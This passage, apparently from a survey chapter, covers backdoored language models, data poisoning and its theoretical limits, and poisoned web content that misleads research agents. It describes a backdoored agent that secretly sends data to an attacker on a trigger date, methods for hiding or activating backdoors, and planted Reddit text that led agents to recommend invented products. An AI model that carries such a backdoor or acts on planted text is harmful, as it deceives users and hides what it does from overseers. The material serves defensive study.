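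### Downloaded models and datasets

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between two threats in a downloaded model. One is malicious code in the model's files, which runs when somebody loads them. The other is a backdoor in the weights, which makes the model behave differently when it encounters a trigger. Ordinary malware scanners can look for malicious code, but the backdoor consists only of numbers, so there is no code for them to find.

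Sharing models gives attackers more reason to plant backdoors, because one doctored model can end up in many products. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a developer can also unknowingly train on poisoned data and then publish the resulting model. A downloaded dataset can therefore cause the same damage as a downloaded model once someone trains on it.

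A model's answers may not show that it has been corrupted. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open agent with a backdoor that depends on the date. On a trigger date, the agent makes an extra tool call that sends data to the attacker, but its reply to the user stays the same. Testers therefore have to inspect such an agent's actions as well as its replies.

### Whether backdoors survive further training

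In the best-known experiments on removing backdoors, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The adversarial training made them harder to detect. One likely reason they survived is that training corrects a model's behaviour on the inputs used in training, and none of those inputs contained the trigger.

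Backdoors can weaken, though, as Souly and colleagues' German backdoor slowly did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports some success with a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input. This improved backdoor removal in the tested models without anyone knowing the trigger.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model activates a hidden backdoor. An organisation could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

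### What scanners detect

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a backdoor scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It works because models tend to memorise the examples that gave them a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects the model's output under 510 different settings. It then looks for recurring strings and tests whether any has the typical effects of a trigger. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

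For backdoors that produce a fixed output, *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

False alarms matter because most downloaded models are presumably clean. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones. The scan is still useful if somebody can investigate all 109, but a flag alone would be weak evidence against a publisher.

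Scanners can also fail when conditions change slightly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a scanner that looks for backdoors in the changes fine-tuning makes to small models. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A corrected version flagged neither and still caught every backdoor in that test. For diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models.

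Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

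*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing such methods. The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison. Someone who has downloaded a model is in roughly the same position.

### Undetectable backdoors

All these scanners look for traces that ordinary backdoors leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can sometimes avoid leaving any trace that a detector could find in a feasible amount of time. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the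 requested amount.

One of their proofs applies to any classifier if the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The doctored classifier changes its decision when an application contains a valid code. If the signature scheme is secure, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the doctored classifier differs from the original without the key.

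In the other proofs, the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. These proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, neural networks with a single hidden layer and models based on random Fourier features. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. To detect this, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are infeasible, such as certain lattice problems that also underlie some modern encryption.

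These proofs rule out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor in every model, but they don't show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. They left open whether the backdoors that withstand full inspection can also survive it.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only supplies poisoned data is in a weaker position. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a model that also recognises it. A trigger that is easy to plant through labels therefore can't be infeasible to learn from them. The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of inputs with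 and without the trigger, which are often hard to obtain. The result therefore helps a defender who has already caught an attack to block new versions of it, but it doesn't help anyone discover that a model has a backdoor.

### Which remedies work

Checking whether raters agree is a good defence against a hostile minority. If an attacker controls 5% of the raters and three randomly assigned raters judge each comparison, the attacker has a majority on only 0.7% of comparisons. That is well below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt the assistant, though still above the 0.5% that damaged the reward model. The developer has to pay for three times as many ratings. Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would also help. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, the same people did both.

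Checking whether raters agree does not catch mistakes that most of them share. If 60% of raters prefer the fluent wrong answer about the drug, a majority of three raters will prefer it about 65% of the time. The rater who disagrees may be the only pharmacist among them, so a developer who removes dissenters could make the data worse. Questions of fact need raters who know the subject or can look up the answer. A developer can limit how much the votes from any one user account count, although an attacker can open more accounts.

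Audits of purchased data work best on errors that a reader can recognise. If 0.5% of a dataset is bad, a random sample of 500 examples has a 92% chance of including at least one bad example. The auditor still has to recognise it, which is difficult in safety data because such data contains harmful requests on purpose. Asking the vendor which model wrote the data is more useful against subliminal learning. If that model shares a base model with the buyer's assistant, the buyer can request data from a different model. The buyer can also train a trial copy on the data and test how its behaviour changes.

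A publisher's digital signature on a model or dataset shows only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. This stops an attacker who replaces the file on a download site, but a publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger check, in which the trainer proves that it ran the agreed procedure and the buyer supplies the random numbers. This would block the tampering in their example, but it would be much more expensive than ordinary training, and it doesn't suit a buyer who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the procedure.

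Testing a model for changes after each training step can catch faults whatever their source. A developer that keeps the previous version can compare the two and undo a step that went wrong. The tests must cover subjects that the new data never mentions, because emergent misalignment can appear in unrelated subjects. They should also use the product's system prompts, since Qwen's preference for wolves almost disappeared when the system prompt was empty. For agents, the tests must include tool calls.

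Such tests can still miss a backdoor if none of the test inputs contains the trigger. A developer can try different dates and a wide range of subjects, but can't try every possible phrase. Monitoring the model in use may therefore be more promising than looking for the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that almost perfectly recognised when a backdoor became active, based on the model's internal activity. Some of them did so without any examples of the trigger. Those results come from models in which researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

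## How much corruption a learner can tolerate

Audits and scanners miss some bad data, which then reaches the learner. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved how much harm a given amount can do. Unlike most of the defences discussed so far, these proofs hold against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only under conditions that matter a great deal for language models.

### One false reading in ten

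Suppose a laboratory measures the active ingredient in ten tablets and gets 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75 milligrams. The mean and the median are both 70.5. An adversary then replaces the 75 with 1,075. The mean rises to 170.5, and the adversary can raise it as high as they like by choosing a bigger number. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth readings in order, so it doesn't change. Replacing the 66 instead would raise the median to 71.5, which is the highest any single replacement can make it.

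Four false readings could push the median to 74.5, which is a poor estimate but still within the range of the true readings. With five, the sixth reading in sorted order is false, so the adversary can move the median without limit.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) informally defines the breakdown point as the fraction of observations an adversary would need to control to corrupt an estimate completely. For these ten tablets, it is 10% for the mean and 50% for the median. One false reading in a million can ruin a mean, so the mean's breakdown point is practically zero in large datasets, while the median's stays at about half. If an adversary controls more than half the data, the false data can look just like the honest data. Some algorithms the paper cites can cope with a corrupted majority, but they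 return a short list of candidate answers, and someone with other information has to choose between them.

### The contamination model

The breakdown point only marks when an estimate becomes useless. To find out how wrong the estimate can be below that level of corruption, researchers use a contamination model, in which an adversary can set a fraction $\eta$ of the data to any values and the rest is uncorrupted.

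In the weaker model, malicious noise, the adversary supplies each example with probability $\eta$. In the stronger one, known as nasty noise or strong contamination, the adversary sees the whole honest dataset before deciding which examples to replace. They could remove pages that give the right schedule for our weekly drug as well as add wrong ones. Adding pages to the web is much easier than removing other people's, so malicious noise probably describes most pretraining data better. Someone who broke into a company's store of ratings would be closer to the stronger adversary.

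Both versions cover errant information, because an adversary could produce any pattern of errors that honest people could. But they can overstate its harm. If mistakes flip the right answer at random, a learner can often reach any desired accuracy with enough data, provided the error rate is clearly below half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this with adversarial errors, where the noise rate essentially sets a minimum for the learner's error. More data doesn't lower that minimum if the adversary's share of the data stays the same.

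### Kearns and Li's limit

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, calculated where the floor is. To guarantee an error rate below $e$, a learner needs the malicious share to satisfy

$$\eta < \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

A guarantee of at most 5% error therefore allows at most about 4.8% corruption, and a guarantee of at most 10% error allows about 9.1%. The limit applies to any learning method, however much data and computing power it uses. It assumes that the learner must work for any mix of ordinary inputs and is choosing between at least two rules that differ in a few basic ways.

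The proof describes two situations that produce identical data. In a simplified version, 5% of drug questions are about our weekly drug, and a learner trains on 10,000 honest examples, 500 of which have the answer "weekly". The adversary adds 500 examples with the answer "daily", which make up 4.76% of the new total of 10,500. In the second situation, the drug should be taken daily, so the 500 honest examples have the answer "daily" and the adversary adds 500 with the answer "weekly". The learner gets the same 10,500 examples in both situations, so it must give the same answer. That answer is wrong in one of them, and there the learner fails on 5% of drug questions.

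A learner can get close to this limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, though finding that rule may take an infeasible amount of computing. The learner also needs more data as the noise rate approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, part of the required number of examples grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the actual noise rate and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples that part.

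Learners that see only positive examples tolerate much less corruption. Kearns and Li show that if a rule is a list of required features chosen from $n$ yes-or-no features, such a learner with a target error of $e$ can tolerate corruption in less than $e/(n-1)$ of its examples. With 101 features and a target error of 5%, that limit is 0.05%.

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that a learner can do better by answering at random. In the drug example, a learner that tosses a coin on every question about the drug is wrong on 2.5% of all questions in both cases. Blanc proved that, with a reasonable amount of data, a learner can always reduce its error to about half of the best that a fixed rule can guarantee. Earlier methods needed an enormous dataset. A coin toss doesn't help a patient, but the learner can report a probability instead, as a weather forecast does. An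 assistant that reports an even split between "weekly" and "daily" gives the patient a reason to call the pharmacy.

The stronger adversary does about twice as much damage. If 1,000 of 10,000 honest examples concern the drug, replacing 500 of them with false ones leaves an even split between true and false, so 5% corruption can cause 10% error. Letting the learner randomize its answers lowers the best guaranteed error bound from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$. Blanc also shows that the bound falls to $\eta$ if the learner has a trustworthy sample of ordinary inputs, even without the answers. A developer could therefore benefit from a clean collection of real questions even if nobody has checked the answers.

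I would not read the limit as a reason to give up at 4.8%, though.

The two cases look identical only because the learner has nothing except the examples and treats them all alike. If it also had the manufacturer's leaflet, or had a record that 500 of the examples came from anonymous accounts, it could tell the cases apart.

### Why many dimensions make it harder

The tablets had one number each, but machine-learning systems typically represent a document or an image with thousands of numbers, which can make an adversary's false data harder to detect. Suppose honest data points have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions. A typical point then lies about 100 units from the mean, because distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. An adversary who controls 1% of the points can place them all 100 units from the mean in the same direction. None of them is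 unusually far from the mean, but together they shift it by 1 unit.

Taking the median in each dimension separately doesn't solve this. Each median may be off by only about 0.01, but across 10,000 dimensions these errors combine into an error of about 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has the same weakness. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the median, is robust, but the fastest known algorithms for computing it take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

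Their solution relies on the fact that corrupted points can't move the mean far without increasing the variance. In the example, the adversary's points add about 1% of $100^2$, or 100, to the variance in their direction, which would be 1 in uncorrupted data. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is about what uncorrupted data would produce, it accepts the mean. Otherwise it removes points that lie far out in that direction, most of them corrupted, and checks again.

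The resulting error is nearly proportional to the corrupted share and doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Earlier efficient methods tolerated less corruption as the number of dimensions grew. However, the proof assumes we know roughly what honest data look like, for instance that they follow a bell curve. Later research relaxed this assumption, but web text has no such simple shape. This kind of filter might well remove honest pages in a rare language because they, like corrupted data, lie far out in one direction.

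### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) makes no assumptions about the honest data. Its method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so inserting or deleting one doesn't move the others. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

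Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for the leading answer and 60 for the runner-up. Each vote an adversary switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap of 90 by two, so 45 changes produce a tie at 105 each. The system breaks ties by a fixed order, so the leader still wins after up to 45 changes if it comes first in that order, and up to 44 if it doesn't. This holds whatever the inserted examples contain, because the calculation assumes that a single example can control a model's vote.

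The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column shows the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed answer.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
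|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Using more models allows a wider gap between the leader and the runner-up, but only if the models still mostly agree. On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 models made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. The median guarantee with 250 models was only five changes, or 0.01% of the training set, so a lead of 150 to 60 was evidently not typical.

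Training takes fairly little computation because each example goes to only one model. The 250 photograph models took 0.58 minutes each, or about two and a half hours in total on one graphics processor. Using the system takes more computation because all 250 models have to process every question.

The results are much better if the adversary can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general features from the whole unlabelled dataset, and each uses only its own part of the labels. With 250 models, this version reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 124 changed labels. A developer who trusts a set of answers but not the people rating them is in a similar position.

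Later methods improved on the original. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), for instance, uses each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper bound on how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, splitting the data and voting comes within a constant factor of that bound, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples, rather than from better voting.

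### Guarantees for language models

These image experiments are old, and guarantees of this kind have only recently reached language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, describe theirs as the first for generated text. Text is harder than image labels because a model writes one token at a time, and changing an early token affects all the later ones. A simple vote over whole responses also works poorly because there are too many possible answers, and models that agree on the substance may word it differently.

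Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that the adversary can't change the text at all, and validity means that they can't make the system produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the 250-model vote, the runner-up can tie with the leader after 45 changes, but a harmful answer that starts with no votes needs 75.

The paper's largest test split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each. For the median request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the combined system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, although running the copies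 in parallel would remove most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but reduced its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee from 249 examples to 163.

The guarantees for ordinary conversation were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies each of three models, with one to four billion parameters, on human preference data. The best method guaranteed that roughly the first eight tokens of a response would stay the same if one training example was changed, and about one token if nine were changed. Voting did better in practice than the proofs guarantee. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the preference data with an existing attack, the highest success rate fell from 48.9% on a single model to 5.7% on the corresponding group, though an attack designed to beat the voting might do better.

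All of these guarantees cover only fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-using models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every copy, and all 500 could give the attacker's answer. No comparable guarantee seems to exist for pretraining a large language model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) offers guarantees without splitting the data, but acknowledges that splitting works on larger models.

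### Why average-error guarantees miss backdoors

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. That is about 1/30,000 of the 4.8% corruption that a learner can supposedly tolerate while keeping its error below 5%.

The two results are compatible because Kearns and Li's limit concerns average error on ordinary inputs. For a corrupted share of 0.00016%, their formula gives a best guaranteed error of about 0.00016%, or one ordinary input in 625,000. A backdoor that works every time stays within this guarantee as long as its trigger appears in a smaller share of ordinary inputs, and an odd string of characters practically never appears by accident. The backdoors Souly and colleagues tested were also precise. Models trained to switch to German after one phrase kept writing English after a similar-looking one.

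Kearns and Li note that a learner may in effect ignore extremely unlikely inputs, because they add negligible error. This is reasonable if the inputs in use come from the same source as the honest training data, as their model assumes. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every input they send, so the error rate on those inputs can be 100% while the error rate on everyone else's hardly changes.

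Requiring a smaller average error doesn't help much. To guarantee an error of one in a billion, the learner could tolerate at most about one corrupted example in a billion. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 260 tokens, far fewer than the 1,680 in an average poisoned document. The theorem is about classifiers, so these figures only illustrate the scale. The variance filter can also miss rare corruption. If 0.00016% of the points lie 100 units out in one direction, they raise the variance in that direction by only 1.6% and barely move the mean, so the filter is unlikely to remove them.

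Splitting and voting provides a guarantee for each individual answer, which is more useful here. Researchers disagree about whether this guarantee covers backdoors. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* claims that partitioning methods can't be used to reason about them, while *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that these methods protect against backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The guarantee applies to an input that contains a trigger, because it applies to any input the models have voted on. But it can't show in advance that every possible trigger will fail, and it doesn't help if the added text would fool even a clean model. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

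Applying the method to pretraining would also greatly reduce capability. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires about 500 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens among them would give each model 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which is 500 times smaller than the one the developer wanted to protect.

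In practice, an attacker would probably need far more than 250 documents to beat such a vote. The guarantee assumes that one document can capture a model, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments even 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. If each small model took 250 documents to capture, capturing 251 of the 500 would take about 63,000. Nobody has tested this on models that small, and they may be easier to capture.

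## Misleading evidence in search results and documents

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a falsehood published after its training ended. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, usually with a short extract from each. The system picks some of the pages, often cuts them to fit a word limit, and places the text in the model's context. The model then writes an answer using both this text and what it learned in training. The process is much the same when the system searches a company's own files.

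An AI system that answers from search results may select bad pages, and the model may then give them too much weight relative to the other pages or its own learned knowledge.

### How much several sources should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard for weighing sources. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone checks it, and three sources that are each right 70% of the time assert it. Each source multiplies the odds by $0.7/0.3$, or $7/3$. If the three are independent, the odds become

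$$\frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^3\approx 1.41,$$

and belief rises to about 59%. If two of them copied the first, they would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, so only one factor of $7/3$ applies and belief rises to about 21%.

A planted page should leave belief at 10%, because its author would assert the claim whether or not it was true. A reader usually can't tell which pages are planted. If a page has an even chance of being planted, and is otherwise right 70% of the time, it should raise belief from 10% to only about 13%.

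The model's prior comes from its training. Suppose it learned that our drug is almost certainly taken weekly, with a 1% chance that it is taken daily. A forum post that says "daily" should raise this chance to about 2% if such posts are right 70% of the time. A manufacturer's notice that says the same should raise it to about 91% if such notices are right 99.9% of the time. Neither the training nor the page should always override the other. How much the page should count depends on who wrote it, which is hard to judge from text that anyone can imitate.

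### Which pages reach the model

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a report with citations, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that they keep returning to the same few pages. The researchers gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, the same user-written page came up for more than one question. Someone who comments on such a page can therefore reach people whose questions they have never seen.

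To avoid misleading real users, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the extract from one page. If $E$ means that the planted text reaches the model and $M$ that the report mentions the invented name, then

$$\Pr(M)=\Pr(E)\times\Pr(M\mid E),$$

because the name never appeared without exposure.

| System | Planted text reached the model | Name mentioned, if it did | Name mentioned, overall |
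|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Surrounding the planted text with genuine text helped little. In a second test, the systems read whole Reddit threads, and a longer planted passage made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. They still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the passage reached them. The topic mattered more. STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance service every time the text reached it, but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model was more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency.

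After the researchers released a draft, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already attempting such attacks there. The researchers then simulated one with 460 questions about supplements, and in 46 of its reports Co-STORM recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers couldn't attack commercial systems without posting false text on the real web, so they only counted those systems' citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written pages, while OpenAI's Deep Research took three out of 748. OpenAI's product may be much less exposed, although a system can also use pages it doesn't cite. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026) presents the research as a way to fool ChatGPT, which the researchers never tested. Antipov also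 reports Reddit's reply that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and may ask owners of suspicious accounts to confirm they are human.

Some real cases have been reported, but they are poorly measured. Marketplace mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Fake support numbers are more dangerous. IlSoftware.it describes a campaign called Dark Sourcery, in which fraudsters publish posts, PDFs, reviews and help pages with false contact details for real companies, including airlines and banks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a helpline may then call the fraudsters without ever seeing the page. Vigilance Security, the firm that described the campaign, counted at least 374 affected companies. Nobody has independently confirmed that count, and it doesn't measure how many people received a false phone number or lost money.

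### Impossible statistics

In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Pradhan and Goley studied how models weigh sources already in the context. They reported more than a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. The model then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, the focal source, supported its figure. It gave no support, described a plausible method (with valid statistics, impossible statistics or no statistics), or used technical jargon that didn't fit the problem.

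The impossible statistics could not have come from the method described. In the retention scenario, for example, a survey of 2,400 customers reported 75% retention with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, so the reported one was nearly 60 times too narrow.

Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the focal source with a Source Preference Index,

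$$\text{SPI}=\frac{m-o}{f-o},$$

where $f$ is the figure that the focal source gave, $o$ is the average figure from the other sources that took a side, and $m$ is the estimate that the model settled on. An index of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the focal source. In one trial, the others put retention at about 82% and the focal source put it at 49%. Sonnet 4.5 noted that the confidence interval was suspiciously tight, then settled on 52% to 55%. Its index was therefore between 0.82 and 0.91.

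The models usually recognised the problem when the researchers showed them the claim alone and asked for a statistical review. They identified the specific flaw in 95% to 100% of retention claims. For disease prevalence, five models identified it in 75% to 97% of claims, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model exceeded 23% for advertising, where the flaw was a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. The lowest p-value such an experiment can produce is about 0.0003. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so they were better at explaining a flaw than at deciding whether there was one.

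When the models had to combine sources, they mostly treated the impossible statistics as real. Adding them to a plausible method increased the focal source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. For instance, if the source's influence index was 0.40 with the method alone and 0.60 with valid statistics added, it would be about 0.55 with impossible ones. Impossible statistics should not have increased the source's influence at all, and arguably should have reduced it. The models also picked the source with impossible statistics as the most credible of the four 76% to 100% of the time. Jargon that didn't fit the problem had little effect, so technical language alone does not explain these results.

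The researchers could read the reasoning of five of the models. In the retention scenario, where the flaw was easiest to find, these models questioned the statistic in 12% to 29% of trials, and often endorsed the source anyway.

How a source presented its figure mattered most when no other source agreed with it. Preferring one well-documented estimate to three bare assertions can be sensible, but the same preference means a planted page could gain most from looking rigorous when all the honest pages contradict it.

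### Why warnings produced general distrust

Telling the models to think critically about all the sources made almost no difference. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced their reliance on impossible statistics, but usually reduced their reliance on valid ones about as much. For Sonnet 4.5, the index fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones.

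Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest a reason. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the activity of Qwen and OLMo to tell valid statistics from impossible ones, then tested them on a different subject. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read a claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when they read it among other sources. A similar classifier could still detect whether the method sounded appropriate. So a warning could make the models more suspicious of statistical claims in general, but the models had little usable information about which claims to suspect. Pradhan and Goley think training is responsible, because published statistics are nearly always consistent and a model rarely has to check them.

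They also tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. The table shows the index before and after.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no warning | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no warning | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
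| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley also call this blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh. The gap between how much models relied on valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, and GPT-5.4 relied on valid ones almost as much as before. The checklist is still not a practical defence, because whoever writes it has to know the errors in advance. The experiments also used a fixed chat among four colleagues, and models may weigh web pages differently.

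### Accepting corrections and resisting manipulation

A model that never changed its answers would resist every planted claim, but it would also resist every correction. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) measured resistance to false claims separately from resistance to corrections in seven models. The pressure came from simulated users rather than third parties, but the situation was similar because something in the model's context contradicted what it had learned.

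The researchers first found questions that each model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered wrongly. A user then disagreed in the same way in both cases, pushing the model towards a wrong answer in the first and the right answer in the second. The hit rate $H$ is how often the model gave in when the user was right, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often it gave in when the user was wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study epistemic vigilance, combines them as

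$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model distinguishes correction from manipulation. Bias, $c$, measures its general reluctance to give in. A model that accepts 90% of corrections and 60% of manipulations has a $d'$ of about 1.03, and so does one that accepts 40% and 10%. The second resists manipulation far more often, but it is no better at recognising it.

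When the user was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations. The rate was 53% to 81% for three small Ministral models, 55% to 97% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 96% to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. The GPT-6 models also had the highest sensitivity, between 1.5 and 1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek scored below 0.9. Llama gave in so often, whether the user was right or wrong, that the researchers couldn't estimate its sensitivity reliably.

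Citing a textbook had more effect than insisting forcefully. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at distinguishing correction from manipulation. The user named the book but didn't quote it. The books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real textbooks could have done better with citations. Stronger wording made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in.

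Models that abandoned correct answers didn't necessarily take forbidden actions. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five of them, including Llama, each had 960 conversations without valid verification and never broke this rule. They could check whether the system had verified the user, but they had nothing as definite to check when answering a question about law or chemistry.

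Instructing models to change an answer only for a reason that held up when rechecked made some of them change their answers less often without making them better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones. When a user claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%. Llama was the only one of the three models tested that clearly got better at telling the two apart, and part of that gain came from no longer giving in almost every time.

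### Audits of commercial chatbots

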